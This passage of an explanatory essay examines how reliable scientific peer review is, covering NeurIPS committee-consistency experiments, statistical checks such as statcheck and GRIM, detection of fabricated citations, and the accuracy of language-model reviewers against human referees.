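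Buying fifty citations would make no difference to a paper that already has thousands, but most papers have few. A committee comparing a candidate who has 20 citations with one who has 60 could easily pick the one who bought the extra citations. The count was a better measure of influence when Garfield proposed it in 1955, because nobody then stood to gain by inflating it.

### Two committees, the same papers

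Referees at least read the papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested their verdicts by having two groups judge the same papers independently. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

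Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version in 2021, when the conference had 9,122 submissions, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The referees didn't know that a second committee had the same paper, but the paper's authors did, and the organisers asked them to reply to each set of reviews independently.

To interpret the results, it helps to work out how often two committees would disagree if they chose at random. If each accepts a share a of the papers, the chance that one accepts a given paper and the other rejects it is

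2a(1 − a)

When both accept a quarter, for example, they disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Disagreements | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the list of accepted papers would have been different with other referees. The 2021 figure also slightly overstates agreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%, compared with the 38.7% expected by chance.

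Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues later asked the people who had overseen the reviews about papers on which the committees differed. In 48% of the answers they said the paper could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. If near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. In other cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

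The authors may have added to the disagreement by replying, for 50 papers, only to the committee that had given the higher scores. This probably didn't help their case with the other committee.

The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one chose 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one shared paper.

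NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, yet its committees were about as consistent as before. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ICLR from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. Huang fitted a statistical model to the scores and used it to simulate two independent committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on an estimated 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend as submissions grew 24-fold. The model somewhat overstates consistency, since it predicts 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS papers on which the actual rate was 26.6%.

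These results count against the idea that growth has made reviewing more random, but they don't rule out that its quality has declined. If referees have less time and all check proofs less carefully, two committees could miss the same mistake and still agree.

### How many referees it takes

NeurIPS referees are not unusually inconsistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and estimated the average reliability of a single referee as 0.34. About a third of the variation in scores therefore came from differences between manuscripts, and the rest from differences between the referees who read them.

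For studies of verdicts such as "accept" or "reject", they used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if referees agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.17. On the same scale, the NeurIPS committees of 2021 scored about 0.34, since their 23.0% disagreement was about a third lower than the 35.1% expected by chance. Committees should agree more than individual referees do, because each committee combines the opinions of several referees who also discuss the paper.

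The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much an average of several referees improves on one. Call one referee's reliability r, so that a share r of the variation in scores reflects the papers and a share 1 − r reflects the referees. Averaging the scores of k referees leaves the first share as it is and divides the second by k, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is therefore

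R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.34 and three referees, this is 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61.

Even 0.34 may be too high. Bornmann and colleagues found that small studies reported higher agreement than large ones, probably because journals were less willing to publish small studies that found low agreement. A method that gives more weight to the large studies yields 0.23.

| Number of referees | Reliability if r = 0.34 | Reliability if r = 0.23 |
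|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as good reliability. Reaching it would take six referees on the optimistic figure and ten on the other. At the six hours per report that Aczel and colleagues assume, each round of review would take 36 to 60 hours of expert time.

Reviewers of grant applications also often disagree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 for one reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of a panel. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites similar reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviewers, but also cites two studies that found much better agreement.

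Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits, which suggests that funders couldn't solve the problem by retraining or dropping a few harsh or careless reviewers. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. After adjusting the 2014 scores for each referee's usual severity, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the remaining variation was opinion that other referees of the same paper didn't share.

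Some of that disagreement is useful. An editor might send the hip trial to a statistician and a physiotherapist. The statistician objects that too many patients dropped out, while the physiotherapist thinks the programme is excellent and that hospitals could easily adopt it. Their scores differ because they know different things. The editor would have learned less from two statisticians, even though they would have agreed more. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who argue for this reason that close agreement can be a sign of badly chosen referees. This is a good reason to choose varied referees, but hardly a reason to let the decision depend on which two happened to be available.

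The formula also doesn't measure whether referees are right. It assumes that their individual quirks cancel out, so any prejudice they all share counts as a real difference between papers. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references, which would always agree but whose decisions would be worthless.

### Do referees' scores predict citations?

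By 2021 the papers from the 2014 conference had seven years of citations, so Cortes and Lawrence could compare the two proxies. They took the logarithm of each paper's citation count, so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate, and measured its correlation with various scores. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the referees' quality scores and later citations was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The referees' answers to a separate question about whether the work might have a major impact correlated slightly more with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor, at 0.25, was how confident the referees said they were in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that referees feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to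 cite.

Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. For these papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewing in 2014 was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

That goes a little beyond the evidence. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and any measure struggles to predict much within a narrow range. Among professional basketball players, for example, height is a poor guide to who scores most points, although it strongly affects who becomes a professional. The rejected papers probably covered a wider range of scores, which would produce a stronger correlation even if referees judged both groups equally well. A correlation of 0.22 is also weak, accounting for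 only about 5% of the variation.

A weak correlation between referees' scores and citation counts also doesn't show which proxy is inaccurate. A sound paper on an unfashionable problem may deserve its high score but get few citations, while a flawed paper on a popular problem may get many. The same doubt applies to Knight's finding that acceptance at ICLR predicts citations less well than it used to. At most, the comparison shows that the two proxies measure largely different things, so a machine that predicts one well may predict the other poorly.

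### What it is worth to agree with referees

Developers often report how closely a machine's verdicts match those of human referees, but the NeurIPS figures show that such agreement can mean little. In 2021 the two committees gave the same verdict on 77.0% of the papers. Each committee rejected about 77% of its papers, counting withdrawals, so a program that rejected everything without reading it would have matched a committee about as often as the other committee did. The program's kappa would be zero, but a plain percentage would not reveal the problem.

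A program can agree with referees more closely than they agree with each other without being a better judge of research. If a single referee's reliability is 0.34, the scores of two referees have a correlation of 0.34. A program that predicted exactly what referees have in common, and ignored their individual quirks, would have a correlation with a single referee of the square root of 0.34, or 0.58. It would be predicting the average referee's opinion, whether or not that opinion was right, and some of what referees have in common may be a liking for fashionable topics or polished English.

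The standard can also penalise a machine for being right. Suppose all three referees approve the hip trial, and a machine rejects it because the falls reported in one table don't add up to the total in another. If the machine is correct, it has found an important error, but its agreement score goes down. Wang and colleagues make the related point that machine reviews can resemble human ones, or be helpful, without being reliable. Measuring agreement with referees is a good way to catch a program whose verdicts are close to random, but it can't show that a program is as good as a careful referee, or better.

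Defenders of peer review can reply that this judges referees on the wrong task. Ranking papers by merit involves taste, but finding a mistake involves checking, and referees may be much better at that. The reply is plausible, but the 2021 experiment doesn't show, as a popular argument for it claims, that referees recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted only 14.9% of those that the other rejected, but the low acceptance rate would produce a gap like this by itself. If both committees had decided at random, the figures would have been 77.3% and 22.7%. The real ones are both about a third lower, so by this measure acceptances and rejections were equally consistent.

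The best evidence comes from giving referees papers with known errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 referees from The BMJ papers that contained nine major errors each (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). Referees found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference on later papers. They noticed biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection had found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, so finding a serious fault seems to influence their verdicts.

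A referee who finds fewer than three of nine errors has not done impressively. But an editor with three referees can use every error that any of them reports, while their scores can only be averaged. If each referee has a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, the chance that all three miss it is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 36%. Together they would then find nearly six of the nine errors. The true number is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

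Disagreement does no harm here, because two referees who find different errors are more useful than two who find the same ones. An editor can also check an objection such as "these columns don't add up" without trusting the referee who raised it, but can't check a score of 6 out of 10 that way. Testers can give a machine the same test, but they also need to count how often it flags something correct, because a program that flagged every sentence would find all nine errors.

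## Automated checks of single claims

Many programs test one property of a paper, such as whether its averages are mathematically possible or its references exist, and leave the rest to people. The simplest do arithmetic, while the most ambitious use language models to look for mistakes in an argument, or predict whether another team could repeat the result. All of them flag possible problems, and the flags are useful only if they are right often enough to be worth investigating.

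### How often a flag is right

The precision of a check is the share of flagged papers that really have the flaw. It depends on the share of papers that are flawed (b), the share of flawed papers that the check catches (s, which researchers call recall) and the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags (f):

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a publisher runs a check on 10,000 papers, of which 5% are flawed. The check catches 80% of the flawed papers (400 of 500) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones (475 of 9,500). Its precision, the share of its 875 flags that are correct, is therefore 46%.

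Precision falls quickly as flaws become rarer. The same check would have a precision of 80% if a fifth of the papers were flawed, but only 14% if one in a hundred were. Reducing false alarms raises precision much more than catching more flaws does. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of sound papers instead of 5%, its precision would rise from 46% to 81%, whereas catching every flawed paper would raise it only to 51%.

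*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three language models by giving them published articles and asking whether journals had retracted them. Only 0.11% of the answers about articles in good standing wrongly called them retracted. But the collection contained three retracted articles, so 55 of the 63 claims of retraction were false. Some claims included detailed retraction notices that the models had made up.

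Although only 46% of the flags are correct, they reduce the number of papers the publisher has to check from 10,000 to 875, and only about 1% of the unflagged papers are flawed. At an hour per flag, checking the flagged papers would still take 875 hours, or more than two hours for each real flaw. Editors and referees are the obvious people to do this, but they are already short of time. Authors could do it faster because they know the work and have the data, but they also have a motive to dismiss correct flags.

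Involving authors early would also avoid repeated work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that everyone who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument, whereas its author could set out the structure once. An editor should be able to dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two if the author has explained it in the submitted manuscript.

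### Recomputing the statistics

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third. A free program called statcheck uses this to look for mistakes:

1. It searches the article for results in the standard format, such as "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03".
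2. It computes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. Here the answer is 0.07.
3. It compares this with the reported value, allowing for rounding, and flags an inconsistency if they differ.
4. It calls the inconsistency gross if the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, as they do here.

Statcheck can't identify which number is wrong. If someone typed 1.90 instead of 2.30, the p-value of 0.03 is correct and the conclusion stands. The p-value would also be correct if the team had used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Statcheck searches for phrases such as "one-sided" to avoid this false alarm, but papers don't always include them.

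Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major psychology journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. The sample contained 30,717 articles, according to *Multibridge*, and statcheck could extract results from just over half of them. About half of the articles that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* gives much lower rates per p-value, 9.7% for all inconsistencies and 1.4% for gross ones. The average rate of inconsistencies had been stable or falling.

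Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that authors reported as significant. Some authors may have rounded a p-value down on purpose. Honest authors may also check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Journals may also be more likely to publish papers in which typing errors made a result look significant.

In 2016, one of the researchers posted statcheck's reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a website for commenting on published research. Many authors received an automatic notice about their paper, and the German Psychological Society complained that the posts could damage reputations before anyone had confirmed a mistake. Some journals now run statcheck on manuscripts before publication, when authors can still correct a mistake quietly.

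#### Impossible averages

GRIM, a test that Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, requires even less information. Suppose 20 people rate their pain in whole numbers and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The mean is the total of the ratings divided by 20, and the total has to be a whole number. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible.

The mean of N whole numbers must be a multiple of 1/N. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so GRIM would catch about 80% of means that were wrong at random. With 50 people it would catch about half, and with 100 or more it would catch none, because every two-decimal mean is possible. The test is therefore useless for the hip trial's groups of 100 patients, but it suits the small experiments that are common in psychology.

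Brown and Heathers found 71 psychology articles with suitable data. About half reported at least one impossible mean, and more than a fifth reported several. An impossible mean may have an innocent explanation. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 19 ratings with a total of 66 would have a mean of 3.47. The paper should have reported the missing answer, but the result would be fine. Whoever checks the flagged mean needs only the number of answers, not knowledge of pain research.

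### Looking up the references

Language models sometimes invent references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. A program can look for these by searching databases for each cited title. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 this way, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet.

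*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a system for detecting fabricated references. The system used each reference's identification number to retrieve a record, then compared that record with the details given in the citing paper. It filtered the mismatches to remove false alarms and searched four databases for the remaining titles. It classed a reference as fabricated if the title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title existed but had the wrong number.

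The system checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one paper in 458 for 2025, and early 2026 (the first seven weeks) was worse still, at one in 277. The team estimated the system's precision at 91%. If that figure applies to the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 references may be real.

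According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake citations by the time of the audit. The other 1.6% would be about 45 papers, and Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that none of those retractions or corrections dealt with the references. Most publishers presumably didn't know about the fake citations, so their inaction wasn't necessarily a refusal to act.

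The audit probably missed many fabricated references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that a large medical index gives each article, and left out the 23% without one. A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so the system could catch an invented reference only if the reference carried another paper's number. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated precision but not recall.

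Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and found far higher figures. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Even before ChatGPT, some titles could not be matched because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers used that earlier rate of unmatched titles as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to invented references. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

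One study estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were invented in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, while the Lancet audit found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of the year. The missing identifiers could explain much of this gap. But the higher figure depends on the assumption that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old rate, and the method can't show which unmatched references are fake. Neither study proves that a language model invented any particular reference.

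Peer review seems to remove few fake references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the estimated fakes were still there.

#### Tools for checking one paper

An editor with a single manuscript needs a tool that works on one reference list. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five such tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of the references, 33 had problems, such as a nonexistent title or the wrong authors.

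| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. Nearly a third of the references in this test were bad, far more than in a typical paper. If one in a hundred were bad, only about 2% of the references RefChecker flagged would be bad. Badalova and Mayr list misread PDFs and incomplete databases among the tools' common limitations, so better engineering might prevent some of the false alarms.

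People still have to confirm each case. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented after manual checks. The checks were deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also have been fake. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which also used manual checks, found invented references in 20 language-processing conference papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

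A fake reference shows that the authors didn't read at least one of the works they cite, but their own result may still be correct. A real reference may fail to support the sentence that cites it, and a program that only looks up titles won't detect this.

### Mistakes in the argument

Language models can read a paper and search for errors in its proofs or experiments, which can't be looked up in a database. The models have improved quickly at this since 2025.

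The first large test on real mistakes was SPOT, which Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They collected 83 published papers with 91 errors, including faulty proofs and duplicated images, and kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Its precision was 6.1%, so about 15 of every 16 flags matched none of the known errors.

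That precision is probably an underestimate, because Son and colleagues counted any flag that wasn't on their list as false, thinking it highly unlikely that their papers contained other real errors. But in *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues. The model flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and most of the flags the researchers examined were correct.

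The system used one copy of the model to find mistakes and another to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 reported mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. However, they were judging their own system and had chosen only papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in papers that team members had written, and the system found 60% of them.

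Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers classed 86 as potentially serious. The system flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, so a flag alone can't help an editor decide which papers to distrust. The editor would need to know how serious each mistake is, and the system judged this fairly well. The researchers agreed with it on 62 of the 76 confirmed mistakes it had called serious.

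#### Newer models

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) at Google tested a newer model on 29 errors in equations and proofs from the SPOT papers. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Their tool found 89.7% by dividing each paper into sections, giving more computing time to the difficult ones and combining the reports. These figures aren't comparable with the original 21.1%, because the test left out images and used a more lenient grader. The errors were also already public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

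Jayaram and colleagues didn't report precision for this test, but they explain why asking a model repeatedly is a poor strategy. If each attempt produces 10 criticisms and has a 10% chance of including the critical error, somebody has to read about 100 criticisms to find it.

They also offered the tool to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences. Of those who answered a survey, 11.6% at a theory conference and 35.4% at a machine-learning conference said it had found a significant theoretical problem. More than 90% found it helpful, although only 55.8% and 64.8%, respectively, said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. Authors were apparently willing to put up with many false alarms about their own papers, but referees who have to review several papers by other people might be less patient.

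Researchers can test AI reviewers in fields where few authors have admitted mistakes by planting errors in papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71. He had written harder errors after the models found nearly all of his first set, so the result depends partly on how difficult he chose to make the test.

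Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's results caught 93 errors and made 3,641 comments. GPT-5.5 alone caught 71 errors with 512 comments. Anyone who also used the other ten systems would have to read about 140 more comments for each extra error caught, before removing duplicates. Nobody checked whether the comments that didn't identify one of the 93 errors were right.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and ran AI reviewers on both the altered papers and the originals. The best systems caught 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the errors they reported as definite in the originals were false alarms (a precision above 90%), but this figure excludes their more tentative criticisms. Language models judged most of the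 flags, and people checked those judgments on only one paper.

The choice of model mattered most in this test, but giving the model tools sometimes helped. With the same instructions, Anthropic's Claude caught 79.1% of numerical errors in astrophysics by reading alone and 91.1% when it could write and run its own programs. In effect, it wrote its own version of statcheck for each paper. A system that had to download the cited papers caught 46.7% of citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

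### Predicting which results will replicate

A paper can pass all these checks and still report a result that was due to luck. Replication tests for this directly, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to predict its outcome.

Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, trained a program on about a hundred psychology studies that other teams had tried to repeat. The program converted the words of each paper into numbers that reflected how scientists generally use those words, and learned which patterns went with successful replication. On other sets of studies, it predicted the outcome correctly 65–78% of the time. Such accuracy can sound better than it is, because always predicting failure would have been right for more than 60% of the studies in the original psychology project.

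The same researchers later applied this approach to more than 14,000 psychology papers. Crockett, Bai and colleagues (2023) responded with a critique, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*. One problem is that such models score a paper by its wording, which doesn't make its result true. In the psychology project, about half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with about a quarter in social psychology. A model could therefore do fairly well just by recognising the subfield, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two social psychology papers. Yang and colleagues looked for bias by discipline and found none, but the model had so few studies to learn from that they could easily have missed it.

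Experts can also predict whether a study will replicate, either in surveys or in betting markets. In a market, researchers trade contracts that pay out if the study replicates, so the price estimates the probability that it will. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined four such projects in *Predicting replicability*, covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly, and surveys of the same experts did nearly as well. Yang and colleagues claimed similar accuracy for their program, which is much cheaper to run. Markets need dozens of traders, and the bets can't be settled until somebody does the replication.

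In 2019 the American defence research agency DARPA began a programme called SCORE to compare human and machine estimates of confidence in social science. It also paid for replications to test those estimates. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that about half of 164 papers replicated.

A forecaster's precision, the share of its predicted failures that are correct, also depends on the share of studies that fail. Suppose a forecaster is right about 73% of the studies that fail and 73% of those that succeed. Its precision would be 73% in a field where half of studies fail, but only 23% in a field where a tenth do.

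Forecasts that a study won't replicate also take the longest to check. A person can check an impossible mean in minutes and a disputed step in a proof in perhaps an hour. A forecast that the hip trial won't replicate doesn't identify a mistake, so the only way to confirm it is to repeat the trial. Forecasts are more useful for deciding which studies to repeat first than for deciding which to reject.

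### Tidy papers and sound ones

Critics often object that automated checks reward tidy reporting over sound work. A team that reports forty tests in full gives statcheck more chances to find an error than a team that reports only its three best results. Invented data will pass GRIM if the averages are calculated correctly. Correct arithmetic wouldn't have made up for the missing patients and lack of randomisation in the Marseille study of hydroxychloroquine.

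Litvak's results suggest that language models have the same weakness. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, he had deleted a paper's statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, so a careful referee would ask about it.

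Defenders of the checks can reply that wrong numbers do harm even in a good study, because reviewers copy them into systematic reviews. Inconsistent numbers can also be a sign of misconduct. In 2017 Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown used GRIM and similar tests on four papers from a food laboratory at Cornell University and reported about 150 inconsistencies, which gave people a reason to ask for the data. Journals later retracted many of the laboratory's papers, and a university inquiry found misconduct.

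This is a good reason to investigate papers that fail, but not to trust papers that pass. Journals could make omissions easier to notice by requiring authors to state what they measured and whom they excluded. Ma goes further and proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" that lists each claim with its evidence and assumptions. A program can detect an empty entry more easily than a missing sentence, though it can't tell whether a completed entry is honest.

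Authors will also run the checks themselves before submitting. If they correct their p-values, readers benefit, but editors can no longer treat mistakes as a sign of carelessness. If they delete invented references, the list becomes accurate, but they may not have read the remaining works. Replication forecasts based on wording would fare worst, because an author could improve the score by rewriting the paper without making the result more likely to replicate.

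## Language models as reviewers of whole papers

Even when every p-value and reference in a paper is correct, referees still have to judge whether the paper as a whole is sound and worth publishing. A machine reviewer is a language model that reads a whole paper and writes a referee's report on it. Conferences have used machine reviewers to produce extra reviews and to advise human reviewers on theirs, and authors can consult one before they submit. A mistaken criticism does the least harm before submission, because the author can ignore it. A committee that believes a mistaken criticism may reject a good paper.

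### A machine-written review for every paper

Biswas and colleagues built a machine reviewer for the 2026 AAAI conference, whose review process ran from August to November 2025. It wrote one clearly labelled review of each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review, in these steps:

1. A program converts the paper's PDF into text with the equations and tables spelled out, because the model misread them in early tests. The model receives both versions.
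2. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, examines the paper in five stages. They cover its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), its presentation, its evaluations (the experiments and statistics), the correctness of its equations and proofs, and its significance compared with earlier work.
3. During these stages the model can run short programs to check calculations, and can search the web for related published papers.
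4. The model combines its findings into a draft, rereads the draft against the paper to look for unsupported claims, and writes a final version.
5. A second model, o4-mini, looks for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspect the reviews it flags.

The run took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The model rarely invented references. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, the team found one error, a real paper listed under the wrong conference.

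In the first of two rounds, each paper received a report from the machine and at least two human reviews. Senior committee members could read the machine's report when deciding which papers advanced to the second round. Those papers received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to every review, including the machine's, before the committee made its final decisions.

The model was instructed not to give a score or recommend a decision. Biswas and colleagues explain this only by saying that they intended the reviews as additional input. The reviews replaced no human reviewers, so the pilot saved nobody any work. At six hours per review, replacing one human review of each paper would have saved about 138,000 hours. Instead, authors and committee members had another document to read, and some complained about its length.

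#### What the participants thought

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they had seen, human or machine, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The team received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the machine reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They also rated the machine reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to make technical errors of their own (by 0.22). The machine reviews were useful to 53.9% of respondents and not useful to 20.2%.

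Only 2,009 of the responses were about machine reviews. Even if each concerned a different paper, they would cover less than 9% of the papers. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. The ratings record whether people thought a review had found real errors, which is weaker evidence than checking whether it had.

Among committee members, 46.6% said the machine's review included concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said the review omitted points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the reviews were poor at assessing novelty and significance. The machine was apparently more useful for judging validity than importance.

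#### Planted errors

The team also tested the system on 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They used GPT-5.4 to insert 783 errors into copies of these papers, one per copy, and a language model to judge whether each review had identified the error. For comparison, they generated reviews with a single prompt instead of the system's separate stages.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
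|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages clearly helped, but the final draft lost some of what the stages had found. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of those errors, but only 45% reached the authors. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how many of the system's other criticisms were right. A model planted the errors, which may be easier or harder for another model to find than the mistakes people make.

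### Scoring the criticisms one at a time

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to check individual criticisms. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' own referees, and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models saw the version of each paper posted before review, along with any supplementary files and code. They could search the web, but not the publisher's site, where they might have found the human reviews.

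The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clear. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If the criticism had any significance, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
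|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong or unclear more often than the best human reviewer (13.8% for GPT-5.2, compared with 7.7% for the human), but when they were right, their points tended to matter more. On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 did better than the best human, and the other two models showed no statistically significant difference from the best human.

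The design favoured the models in two ways. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained an average of 8.8, and a person who adds a list of small corrections lowers their average score. The researchers also told the models to support every criticism with quotations, which probably raised their scores for evidence. The best human reviewers received 544 ratings that met all three standards, and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many good criticisms from the human reviewer.

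The ratings are uncertain. Two scientists rated the same criticisms for 27 of the papers and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were rated correct, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.28. The scientists agreed on significance 59.9% of the time.

#### Where the machines did worse

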